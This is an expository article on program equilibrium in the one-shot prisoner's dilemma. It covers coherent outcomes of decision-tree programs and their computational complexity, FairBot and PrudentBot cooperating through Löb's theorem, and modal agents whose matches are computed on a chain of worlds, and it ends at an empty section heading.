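Replacing a condition with a logically equivalent one never changes the coherent outcomes, because the definition depends only on whether conditions are true. For example, player 2 can write Copy-Now as "player 1 cooperates" or as "it is not the case that player 1 does not cooperate". A 2010 conference version of the paper makes the same point with a plain double negation. Two CliqueBots whose texts differed in this way would defect against each other, but two Copy-Now programs still have mutual cooperation as a coherent outcome.

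A four-row truth table can show whether two one-round conditions are equivalent, so this language avoids the undecidability of general-purpose languages. But the programs don't need to make that comparison. Copy-Now doesn't test whether its opponent is a copy or an equivalent of itself. It accepts mutual cooperation with any program that also accepts it, including "always cooperate", against which CliqueBot defects. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe the change as replacing "identical" with "producing a certain behaviour, given my behaviour". The change also weakens the objection that two copies are really one player.

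Copy-Now is also unexploitable. It accepts neither outcome in which only one player cooperates, so its player gets 2 or 0 in every coherent outcome.

Van der Hoek and colleagues present two Copy-Now programs as the encoding of Tennenholtz's program in their language. The encoding is inexact, because two CliqueBots can only cooperate, while two Copy-Now programs can also both defect. Whether the pair is a program equilibrium depends on which outcome occurs. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and no other program has a coherent outcome worth more than 2 against Copy-Now. If both defect, each gets 0, and either could have secured 2 by submitting "always cooperate", since CC would then be the only coherent outcome. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove no equilibrium theorem for the language, and they treat coherence as a question to settle before analysing what rational players would submit.

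### How hard it is to find a coherent outcome

An algorithm can quickly check whether a proposed outcome is coherent by evaluating the conditions on the branches taken. Finding a coherent outcome can be much harder, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving one.

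Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. Take the formula "(x or y) and not x". One player stands for x and another for y, and each can either act or do nothing. Both have the program "act if and only if I act", which justifies either choice, so between them they can try every combination of true and false. A third player, z, has this program:

```
if the formula is false and I act, then do nothing
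else act
```

When the choices of x and y make the formula true, z's program requires her to act, and she can do so coherently. When they make it false, it requires her to act if and only if she does nothing, which puts her in the same position as the player who cooperates if and only if she defects. The game therefore has a coherent outcome exactly when some combination of choices by x and y makes the formula true. In this example there is one, with x doing nothing and y acting. Deciding whether a formula can be true is the standard NP-complete problem, so deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is at least as hard. Each way of making the formula true gives a different coherent outcome, so counting the coherent outcomes is as hard as counting those ways.

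The proof uses a separate player for every variable in the formula, and the problem is no longer hard when the number of players is small and fixed. If two players' trees have L final branches each, there are L² pairs of paths, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has four such pairs. Complexity is therefore not an obstacle in the two-player games that most people have used program equilibrium for, but it could be in a vote or a contract among many parties.

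The coherent outcomes of a vote also depend on the mix of programs. If all five members of a committee vote yes if and only if a majority does, the only coherent outcomes are a unanimous yes and a unanimous no. If three members follow the majority and the other two vote yes only if everybody does, a vote of three to two in favour is also coherent.

### When the outcome is unique

Van der Hoek and colleagues give a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome. Say that a player's choice in a given round depends on every choice its condition refers to, directly or through other choices. If no choice depends on itself, there is exactly one coherent outcome, and a simple procedure finds it. The procedure first settles the choices that depend on no others, then those that depend only on choices already settled, and so on until every player has an action in every round.

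Programs whose conditions refer only to the past always satisfy this requirement. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have only one coherent outcome, in which they cooperate in every round. If one of them opens with a defection, the only coherent outcome is that one player cooperates while the other defects, and they swap roles every round. Each then averages 1 per round over an even number of rounds, compared with 2 under steady cooperation.

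The absence of circular dependence is sufficient for a single coherent outcome, but not necessary. If two players both use the condition "if I cooperate, he cooperates", each player's condition depends on both players' behaviour, yet CC is the only coherent outcome.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, the theorem excludes every pair of programs that could support mutual cooperation as a program equilibrium. For example, two programs that each cooperate if the other does form a circle. Without a circle, at least one player must choose unconditionally, and if that player cooperates, the other does best by always defecting, which earns 3.

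### Programs as sets of rules

Logic programming is a style of programming in which the programmer writes if-then rules and the computer works out which facts follow. Van der Hoek and colleagues translate each branch of a tree into a rule that ends in an action. Leaving out the bookkeeping for rounds and positions in the tree, two Copy-Now programs become four rules:

```
if 2 cooperates, then 1 cooperates
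if 2 does not cooperate, then 1 defects
if 1 cooperates, then 2 cooperates
if 1 does not cooperate, then 2 defects
```

A supported model of such rules is a set of facts that obeys all of them and in which every fact is the conclusion of some rule whose conditions hold in the set. The paper's main theorem about logic programs is that coherent outcomes correspond exactly to supported models. Here the two supported models are "both cooperate" and "both defect". Over ten rounds of Copy-Now, either can occur in each round, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1024 coherent outcomes.

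Supported models allow circular reasons, such as player 1 cooperating because player 2 does and player 2 cooperating because player 1 does. Van der Hoek and colleagues compare them with answer sets, which they describe as the dominant way to interpret logic programs. An answer set accepts a fact only if the rules make it necessary. For the four rules above, they find that the single answer set leaves both players' actions undecided, because each program gives its player a reason to act only if the other player's action is already assumed. They have to add a rule that every player takes exactly one action in each round to recover the two coherent outcomes.

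### Whether several outcomes, or none, are a defect

Barasz and colleagues reject the approach, objecting that many interesting cases have several coherent outcomes (which they call fixed points) or none, so the approach does not give an algorithm for choosing an action. The same six people repeat the objection in a workshop paper, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014).

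Van der Hoek and colleagues had already answered a similar complaint in their own paper. They note that a game can have several Nash equilibria, or none if the players may not randomise, and that game theorists keep the concept anyway. They likewise see coherence as a test that an outcome may pass or fail.

The comparison is fair when coherence is used to analyse a set of commitments from outside. A lawyer could use coherence to discover that two contracts contradict each other, or that together they permit two different results. But the comparison does not answer the objection about programs that have to act. When a game has two equilibria, each player still chooses an action, even if the choices fail to match. Two Copy-Now programs have no further instruction for choosing between CC and DD, and a program with no coherent outcome against its opponent has no action it can consistently take.

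An outside rule could settle what happens when several sets of actions satisfy the players' conditions, or none does. In a model of choices that depend on other players' choices, Lorenzo Bastianello and Mehmet Ismail (2021) count a combination of choices as an agreement only if exactly one set of actions satisfies everyone's conditions. Otherwise every player gets 0, the lowest possible payoff in the model. This rule defines the payoffs for every combination, but it treats two Copy-Now players as having failed to agree. A rule that selected the coherent outcome best for both players would let them cooperate, but it wouldn't help pairs that have no coherent outcome.

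FairBot replaces the condition "if he cooperates" with "if I can prove that he cooperates". Two FairBots with enough power to find proofs always cooperate, so they need no outside rule to choose between the two outcomes.

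## FairBot and PrudentBot: cooperating on the strength of a proof

Two FairBots written independently in different programming languages will cooperate, even though neither compares their source code or runs the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a system of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs.

### Proofs about proofs

FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA). The axioms of PA mention only whole numbers, but a number can encode any finite text, including a program, a record of its run, or a proof. PA can therefore express statements such as "program X returns C when given the text of Y" and "the number p encodes a correct proof of A". Logicians write □A, read "box A", for the statement within PA that such a p exists, which means that PA proves A. They write PA ⊢ A to assert from outside the system that PA proves A.

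Martin Löb identified three properties of the box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as follows:

```
(i)    If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A
(ii)   PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
(iii)  PA ⊢ □A → □□A
```

The first holds because checking a proof is a routine calculation that PA can reproduce. The second holds because anyone with a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can join them into a proof of B. The third is that PA itself proves the first.

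The list does not include □A → A, "if PA proves A, then A is true". This is true for every A, since PA proves nothing false about the whole numbers, but PA can rarely prove it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a statement that asserts its own provability, so that PA ⊢ A ↔ □A, is provable. Vladimir Slepnev turned the question into a programming puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). A program searches through all proofs up to some enormous size. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 if the search fails. Both answers look consistent. If such a proof exists, the program returns 1, as proved, and if none exists, it returns 0 and contradicts nothing.

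Löb's theorem settles the matter:

```
If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A
```

PA can prove □A → A ("if A is provable, then A is true") only when it can also prove A. In Slepnev's puzzle, A is the statement "the program returns 1". PA can prove □A → A from the program's code, because the program returns 1 whenever it finds a proof that it does. So A is provable, and the program returns 1 if its search is long enough to reach the proof.

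The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built with the same kind of device as a quine. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A":

```
PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A)
```

Now assume that PA ⊢ □A → A. PA can then prove each of these lines:

```
1. □L → □(□L → A)     from the definition of L, by (i) and (ii)
2. □L → (□□L → □A)    from 1, by (ii)
3. □L → □□L           by (iii)
4. □L → □A            from 2 and 3
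5. □L → A             from 4 and the assumption
6. L                  because line 5 is what L states
7. □L                 from 6, by (i)
8. A                  from 5 and 7
```

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows immediately from Löb's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. When A is a contradiction, written ⊥, the statement □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which means that PA does not prove a contradiction. If PA could prove this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

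### FairBot

```
FairBot(X): if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot" then return C
            else return D
```

FairBot gets access to its own text the same way CliqueBot does. If no proof exists, an unlimited search never ends, so Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic that is true of X exactly when a proof exists. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the same agent as a program that can query an oracle about what is provable. A program that can run needs a proof budget, which is a limit k on the length of the proofs it searches. The results below still hold if k is large enough.

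FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate. Without soundness, FairBot can be exploited. For example, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", so FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

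Barasz and colleagues call the program that always defects DefectBot and the one that always cooperates CooperateBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. It also defects against CliqueBot, which defects against FairBot because their texts differ.

No program can earn more than 2 against FairBot, because earning 3 would require defecting while FairBot cooperates. So if two FairBots cooperate, they are a program equilibrium.

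*Is there only one FairBot?*, a 2026 post, points out that two other rules are equivalent to FairBot's. One is from the harder version of Slepnev's puzzle, in which a program returns 1 if it can prove that it returns the same value as its opponent. The other, which James Payor proposed later, is roughly "cooperate if I can prove that, if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". For Slepnev's rule, if A stands for □B, where B is "my opponent cooperates", then a proof that A and B match would be a proof of □B ↔ B, and by Löb's theorem PA can prove that only if it can prove B.

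### How two FairBots cooperate

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the same statement A, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", describes cooperation by either player. FairBot's code makes □A → A provable, so A follows by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues attribute this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. They consider it an accident that the two players are identical here, and give a second proof that treats them as separate programs.

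Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of the following:

```
1. (□A → B) and (□B → A)
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B)
5. A and B
```

Line 1 comes from reading the two programs. FairBot₂ cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot₁ does, and FairBot₁ cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot₂ does. Line 2 combines these conditions to say that if both statements are provable, both are true. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" can be extended by one step to prove either half. Lines 2 and 3 give line 4, which has the form that Löb's theorem requires, and the theorem then gives line 5.

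PA thus proves that both FairBots cooperate. FairBot₁ finds a proof of B, FairBot₂ finds a proof of A, and each returns C.

The argument uses only the fact that FairBot cooperates *if* it finds a proof. FairBot is unexploitable because it also cooperates *only if* it finds one.

### Why they do not defect

Two Copy-Now programs could coherently both cooperate or both defect. FairBot's rule also seems to allow either outcome. If both FairBots defected, there would be no proof that either cooperates, and FairBot defects when there is no proof.

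The symmetry fails because the same argument does not work for defection. Line 4 would have to become "if PA proves that both defect, then both defect". FairBot₁ defects only if PA does not prove that FairBot₂ cooperates. If PA is consistent, a proof that both defect rules out a proof that FairBot₂ cooperates. If PA is inconsistent, it also proves that FairBot₂ cooperates, so FairBot₁ cooperates. To complete the argument, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. The argument for cooperation avoids this problem because it never needs to show that a proof does not exist.

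Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to FairBot's positive criterion for action, meaning that it cooperates if it finds a proof and defects by default. Suppose instead that two programs each defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate. The five lines above apply with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so these two programs always defect, although their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

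### What the two FairBots have in common

The two FairBots can have entirely different source code, be written in different programming languages, and search for proofs in different systems. Barasz and colleagues require only a common base system S for which Löb's theorem holds. Everything provable in S must be provable in both FairBots' systems, and S must be strong enough to prove that this is so and to prove what the two programs do.

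Write □ₛ for "S proves", and □₁ and □₂ for provability in the two FairBots' own systems. FairBot₁'s code now gives □₁B → A, and FairBot₂'s gives □₂A → B. The argument takes place in S:

```
1. □ₛ(A and B) → (□ₛA and □ₛB)
2. (□ₛA and □ₛB) → (□₂A and □₁B)    because both systems contain S
3. (□₂A and □₁B) → (B and A)        from the two programs' code
4. □ₛ(A and B) → (A and B)          from 1, 2 and 3
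5. A and B                          by Löb's theorem for S
```

Each FairBot finds the proof because its own system contains S.

The two systems can even contradict each other. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. A FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent, because both systems contain PA, which is enough for the argument.

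The second FairBot is still a bad program to submit, because its extra axiom is false. One of the agents described earlier cooperates if and only if PA contains a contradiction, so it always defects. This FairBot can prove that the agent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets −1. A common base system is enough for the two FairBots to cooperate with each other, but each one's safety against other programs depends on its own system being sound.

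Two separately written FairBots are not functionally equivalent either, even when both use PA. If an opponent cooperates only with FairBot₁'s exact text, FairBot₁ cooperates with it and FairBot₂ defects. The two FairBots still cooperate with each other, though they differ in both text and function. FairBot also avoids the coordination problem that players face when they write CliqueBots, because any two FairBots with a suitable base system cooperate. The players still need some agreement about languages, since S must correctly describe what each program's text does.

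### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that takes the extra 1 and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Their solution, PrudentBot, adds a second test:

```
PrudentBot(X): if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
               and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot"
               then return C
               else return D
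```

The second test is meant to detect whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how others treat it. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, since the first test alone ensures that it cooperates only with agents that cooperate with it. Like FairBot, it is a modal agent.

| Opponent | PA proves that it cooperates with PrudentBot | PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot gets | Opponent gets |
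|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | yes | no | 3 | −1 |
| DefectBot | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows follow directly from the definitions. For the third, we need to settle the second test first. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

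Since FairBot passes the second test, PrudentBot's rule against it reduces to "cooperate if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with me". PA can confirm that FairBot passes, since that only requires checking a finished proof. FairBot's rule against PrudentBot has the same form, so the argument for two FairBots applies and both cooperate.

The same reasoning applies when PrudentBot plays itself. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, so PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against it. This again leaves two programs that each cooperate if and only if PA proves that the other does.

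If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would pass the second against FairBot only if PA proved that FairBot defects against DefectBot. But FairBot defects against DefectBot exactly when PA is consistent, so PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The second test would therefore fail, and this version of PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. It would defect against its own copies for the same reason.

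PA+1 is sometimes too weak for PrudentBot's second test. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves *that PA proves* that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But showing that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program, and both get 0. If the second test used PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, the two would cooperate and get 2 each. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system in the second test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, because the first test stays the same.

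### Whether to cooperate with CooperateBot

LaVictoire and colleagues, like Barasz and colleagues, think it a serious fault that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. They concede in a footnote that one might call it no great fault, and a reader might even think it a virtue to repay a program that trusts everyone. Both groups suspect that the intuition in favor of cooperating comes from imagining CooperateBot as a person.

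Their example is someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out. She would otherwise stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make her ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, and "cooperating" means going out and infecting her friends in return for the virus not mutating, which hardly anyone would feel obliged to do.

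The example is humorous but makes a serious point. Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the paper, argued when announcing the result that the world is not divided into agents and non-agents. Any natural process that does not predict what one will do can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and a program that cooperates with all CooperateBots would make concessions to rocks for not falling on it. Barasz and colleagues allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense. And if the player cares enough about the other party's welfare to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, the payoffs no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. This second exception explains much of why exploiting a trusting person seems wrong.

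Slepnev's version of the rule shows how FairBot makes the concession. His program cooperates if it finds a proof that it and its opponent act alike. Since CooperateBot always cooperates, the two act alike exactly when the program cooperates. The program therefore cooperates if and only if it can prove that it cooperates. This is Henkin's question again, and by Löb's theorem the program does cooperate. The proof is correct, but only because the program itself makes the actions match. If the program had been written to defect, CooperateBot would still have cooperated. So a proof that two agents act alike does not show that either agent's action depends on the other's, and PrudentBot's second test is meant to check for that dependence.

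Testing an opponent against DefectBot can fail to show whether PrudentBot could exploit it. Suppose an opponent defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everybody else. It passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2, although PrudentBot could have defected and got 3. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" and says the real question is whether the opponent would defect against *you* if you defected. The commenter proposes SharkBot, which defects when it can establish that the opponent would cooperate even with a provable defector.

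SharkBot also differs in its default. It needs positive evidence before it exploits anyone, whereas a program like PrudentBot defects when it fails to establish that its opponent would retaliate. Another commenter, who prefers SharkBot, objects that a program with little computing power will often fail to establish this against more capable opponents that would retaliate, and so lose the cooperation it could have had. Nobody in the discussion proves that SharkBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. The commenters also run into the problem that PA+1 solves for PrudentBot, which is that showing an opponent will not find some proof requires assuming consistency.

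The benefit of exploiting CooperateBot also depends on which other programs are playing. FairBot scores 2 and PrudentBot scores 0 against an opponent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code, giving the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They argue that we should not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, whereas programs that ignore their opponents are bound to exist.

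The case for PrudentBot would be stronger if searching for proofs slightly reduced an agent's payoff. CooperateBot earns 2 against FairBot without having to search, so in a population of FairBots it would do slightly better than they do. Once CooperateBots become common, DefectBot can earn 3 from each of them. PrudentBot discourages unconditional cooperation by defecting against CooperateBot, which then gets −1.

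## Modal agents: a language in which outcomes can be computed

FairBot and PrudentBot each needed a separate proof for every opponent. Barasz and colleagues also describe a class of agents, called modal agents, for which a short calculation replaces these proofs. The class is much narrower than the set of programs in a general-purpose language, but it includes CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot.

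### Formulas and ranks

A modal agent acts on a formula about what its opponent provably does. The formula may contain the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual "not", "and", "or" and "if", the provability box □, and variables for the opponent's actions. Write p for "the opponent cooperates with me" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". Each agent cooperates if and only if its formula is true:

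```
CooperateBot:   ⊤
DefectBot:      ⊥
FairBot:        □p
PrudentBot:     □p and □(¬□⊥ → ¬q)
```

The second half of PrudentBot's formula expresses its test in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from ¬□⊥, the formula for PA's consistency.

The formula must be fully modalized, meaning that every variable in it is inside a box. FairBot's □p meets this requirement, but Copy-Now's condition, the bare p ("he cooperates"), does not.

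PrudentBot's formula mentions a third agent, DefectBot. To keep agents from referring to one another in a circle, Barasz and colleagues give each agent a rank. An agent of rank 0 considers only how the opponent treats the agent itself. An agent of rank k may also consider how the opponent treats modal agents of lower rank. Writing X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z", X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank below k and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every agent Z, PA proves

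```
X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), ..., Z(Yₙ))
```

FairBot therefore has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1.

### One outcome for every pair

When two agents' actions depend on each other, substituting one condition into the other gives an equation in which an action appears on both sides. In ordinary logic, such an equation can have two solutions, as p ↔ p does, or none, as p ↔ ¬p does. This is why so many pairs of decision-tree programs have several coherent outcomes or none.

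Boxes remove the problem. Logicians call the logic of the provability box GL, after Gödel and Löb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved its main result, the fixed-point theorem, in 1975. If every p in φ(p) lies inside a box, then some formula ψ that does not contain p satisfies

```
GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ)
```

and GL proves that any two such formulas are equivalent. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, a page from an online encyclopedia, works out two examples. The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes Gödel's sentence, which asserts that it is not provable, and its solution is ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent". The equation p ↔ □p describes Henkin's sentence, and its solution is ⊤.

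For two FairBots, let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates". Their formulas give A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, and so A ↔ □□A, whose solution is again ⊤. Theorem 4.7 in *Robust Cooperation* extends this to every pair of modal agents X and Y. One first solves the matches against the lower-ranked agents that the two formulas mention, then substitutes the results and solves the main match. The solution is a formula without variables, and PA proves it equivalent to "X cooperates with Y". So how two modal agents play each other depends only on their formulas and those of the lower-ranked agents they mention.

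The fixed-point theorem also lets an agent's formula refer to the agent's own action, because one can always solve for that action and remove it. For example, Slepnev's rule is a ↔ □(a ↔ p), where a is the program's own action. Solving for a gives FairBot's formula, □p.

### Playing a match on a chain of worlds

A table can give the outcome without any algebra. Imagine a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and fill in both agents' actions at each world by these rules:

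1. The constant ⊤ is true at every world and ⊥ at none. "Not", "and", "or" and "if" work as usual within each world.
2. □A is true at world n if A is true at every world below n.
3. An agent plays C at a world where its formula is true, and D elsewhere.
4. The action that persists as the numbers grow is the agent's actual action.

No world lies below world 0, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. World 0 represents an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. All of these systems are in fact consistent, so the agents' actual actions are the ones they take at high enough worlds.

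A box at world n refers only to lower worlds, so one can fill in the rows in order. The earlier rows determine each new row, so there is only one solution. Two FairBots both play C at world 0, because all boxes are true there. At each later world, both have cooperated at every lower world, so they play C again.

| World | FairBot₁ | FairBot₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | C | C |

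Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at world 0, because an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates. But DefectBot defects at world 0, so the box is false at every later world.

| World | PA proves that DefectBot cooperates | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | C | D |
| 1 | no | D | D |
| 2 | no | D | D |

The table also shows how strong a system must be to prove the result. PA proves a statement without variables exactly when it is true at every world, and PA+n proves it exactly when it is true at every world from n upwards. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false at world 0 and true from world 1 upwards, so PA+1 can prove it but PA cannot.

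Computing the outcome of PrudentBot against FairBot requires the column for FairBot against DefectBot. PrudentBot's PA test passes at a world if FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot at every lower world. Its PA+1 test ignores world 0, so it passes if FairBot defects against DefectBot at every other lower world.

| World | FairBot against DefectBot | PA test | PA+1 test | PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
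| 0 | C | pass | pass | C | C |
| 1 | D | pass | pass | C | C |
| 2 | D | pass | pass | C | C |
| 3 | D | pass | pass | C | C |

A second test in PA would count the C at the top of the second column against FairBot, which is why PrudentBot uses PA+1.

CooperateBot always passes the PA test. It cooperates with DefectBot at world 1, and so fails the PA+1 test from world 2.

| World | PA test | PA+1 test | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
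|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | pass | C | C |
| 1 | pass | pass | C | C |
| 2 | pass | fail | D | C |
| 3 | pass | fail | D | C |

PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3. Its action settles only at world 2, so it takes PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot.

Every such table settles. As *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* explains, a boxed statement can change only once along the chain, from true to false, because once A is false at one world, □A is false at all higher worlds. If two successive rows agree on every boxed statement, all later rows will agree too. A match with n different boxed statements therefore settles by world n at the latest. Boxed statements that the table leaves out count too. The first two rows for PrudentBot against CooperateBot look the same, but □⊥ is true at world 0 and false at world 1, so stopping there would be a mistake.

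### Opponents that provably act alike

A modal agent's formula takes only the opponent's actions as inputs, not its text. It follows, by Theorem 4.8, that if Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that for each opponent PA proves that Y and Z act the same way against it, then every modal agent acts the same way against Y and Z. The proof uses the fact that in GL one can replace a formula with a provably equivalent one anywhere, even inside a box. *A primer on provability logic* describes this property as important and not obvious.

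CliqueBot does not behave like this, since it defects against a functionally equivalent program with a different text. Therefore, no formula can define it as a modal agent.

The theorem requires a *provable* equivalence. The agent that cooperates if and only if PA contains a contradiction has the formula □⊥, and it defects in every actual match, as DefectBot does. An agent with the formula □¬p cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects, so it cooperates with DefectBot. But the agent with formula □⊥ plays C at world 0, which makes □¬p false from world 1, so the agent with formula □¬p defects against it. A modal agent can thus treat two opponents differently even though their actual behaviour is the same, which cannot happen if both opponents always halt.

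### Equivalence relative to a class of opponents

Suppose FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ both use PA but have different texts. Barasz and colleagues do not compare two such FairBots against a common opponent, but how they play against modal agents follows from Theorem 4.7. Both have the formula □p, and the outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas. So against any modal agent, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ take the same action and receive the same action in return, which makes them equivalent within the class of modal agents.

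Outside that class, a simple program can separate them:

```
T(x): if x = the text of FairBot₁ then return C else return D
```

FairBot₁ cooperates with T and FairBot₂ defects against it, so the two are not functionally equivalent. Theorem 4.8 applies only to agents that act alike against everyone, so it would not have been enough to show that modal agents treat these two alike.

T also exploits JustBot, even though JustBot gives the same output as FairBot₁ on every input. JustBot's formula is □r, where r stands for "the opponent cooperates with FairBot₁". This gives it rank 1, whereas FairBot has rank 0. JustBot contains FairBot₁'s text as ordinary data, while FairBot₁ has to refer to its own text by quining.

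| Program facing T | Its action | T's action | It gets | T gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot₁ | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot₂ | D | D | 0 | 0 |
| JustBot | C | D | −1 | 3 |

FairBot₁ and JustBot both cooperate with T because PA proves that T cooperates with FairBot₁. This proof protects FairBot₁ because it is about FairBot₁'s own match with T, but it does not protect JustBot, because T defects against JustBot.

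No modal agent can take advantage of this. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent Z, then PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot₁, so Z does cooperate with FairBot₁. By Theorem 4.8, Z treats JustBot the same way, so it also cooperates with JustBot. JustBot is therefore unexploitable within the class of modal agents, although an agent outside the class can exploit it with one line of text comparison. In an open tournament, where anyone may submit T, it would be a mistake to rely on JustBot's record against modal agents.

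### Why PrudentBot consults a third agent

Barasz and colleagues thought it inelegant that modal agents refer to other, simpler agents, and asked whether an agent of rank 0 could do as well. Theorem 4.10 shows that no rank-0 agent can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with an agent X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If X has rank 0 and PA proves this, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

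To prove this, suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can then prove that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. Because X has rank 0, the only input to its formula is whether the opponent cooperates with it. That input is provably true for both FairBot and CooperateBot, so X must act the same way against both. The argument does not apply to PrudentBot because its formula has a second input, the opponent's action against DefectBot, which differs between FairBot and CooperateBot.

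The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* tries to do without the third agent. Its author worries that an opponent reasoning about a match with DefectBot, when it is really facing PrudentBot, might notice the anomaly and investigate it instead of playing. The proposed design looks only at the actual match but uses two proof systems, a weak one W and a strong one S:

```
if W proves "the opponent cooperates with me" then return D
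else if S proves "the opponent cooperates with me" then return C
else return D
```

The design is meant to exploit opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove and cooperate with those whose cooperation is harder to prove. With PA as W and PA+1 as S, it defects against CooperateBot. Two copies play D at world 0 and C from world 1 onwards, so they cooperate. Against FairBot, however, both players defect, as a commenter points out. FairBot cannot prove that the design gets past its first line.

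The post suggests that a FairBot with a strong enough proof system would cooperate with the design. But FairBot can't cooperate if W can check finite calculations. FairBot cooperates only when there is a finite proof that the design cooperates, and W could verify that proof and conclude that FairBot cooperates. The design would then defect, so the proof would be wrong. This argument doesn't apply if W's proof budget is too small to verify the proof, as in a version the post proposes.

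A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* lists the unexploitable rank-0 agents whose formulas contain no box inside another box. Up to equivalence there are four: ⊥, □⊥, "□p and ¬□⊥", and □p. The agents ⊥ and □⊥ never cooperate in an actual match. The formula "□p and ¬□⊥" is false at world 0, so two copies of that agent both defect there, which makes □p false at every later world and keeps them defecting. Of the four, only □p, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself.

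Nested boxes allow other agents that cooperate with themselves, such as the one with the formula □□p. This agent fails PrudentBot's PA+1 test because it plays C against DefectBot at both world 0 and world 1 of the chain, and the test ignores only world 0.

### Obstacles to a best modal agent

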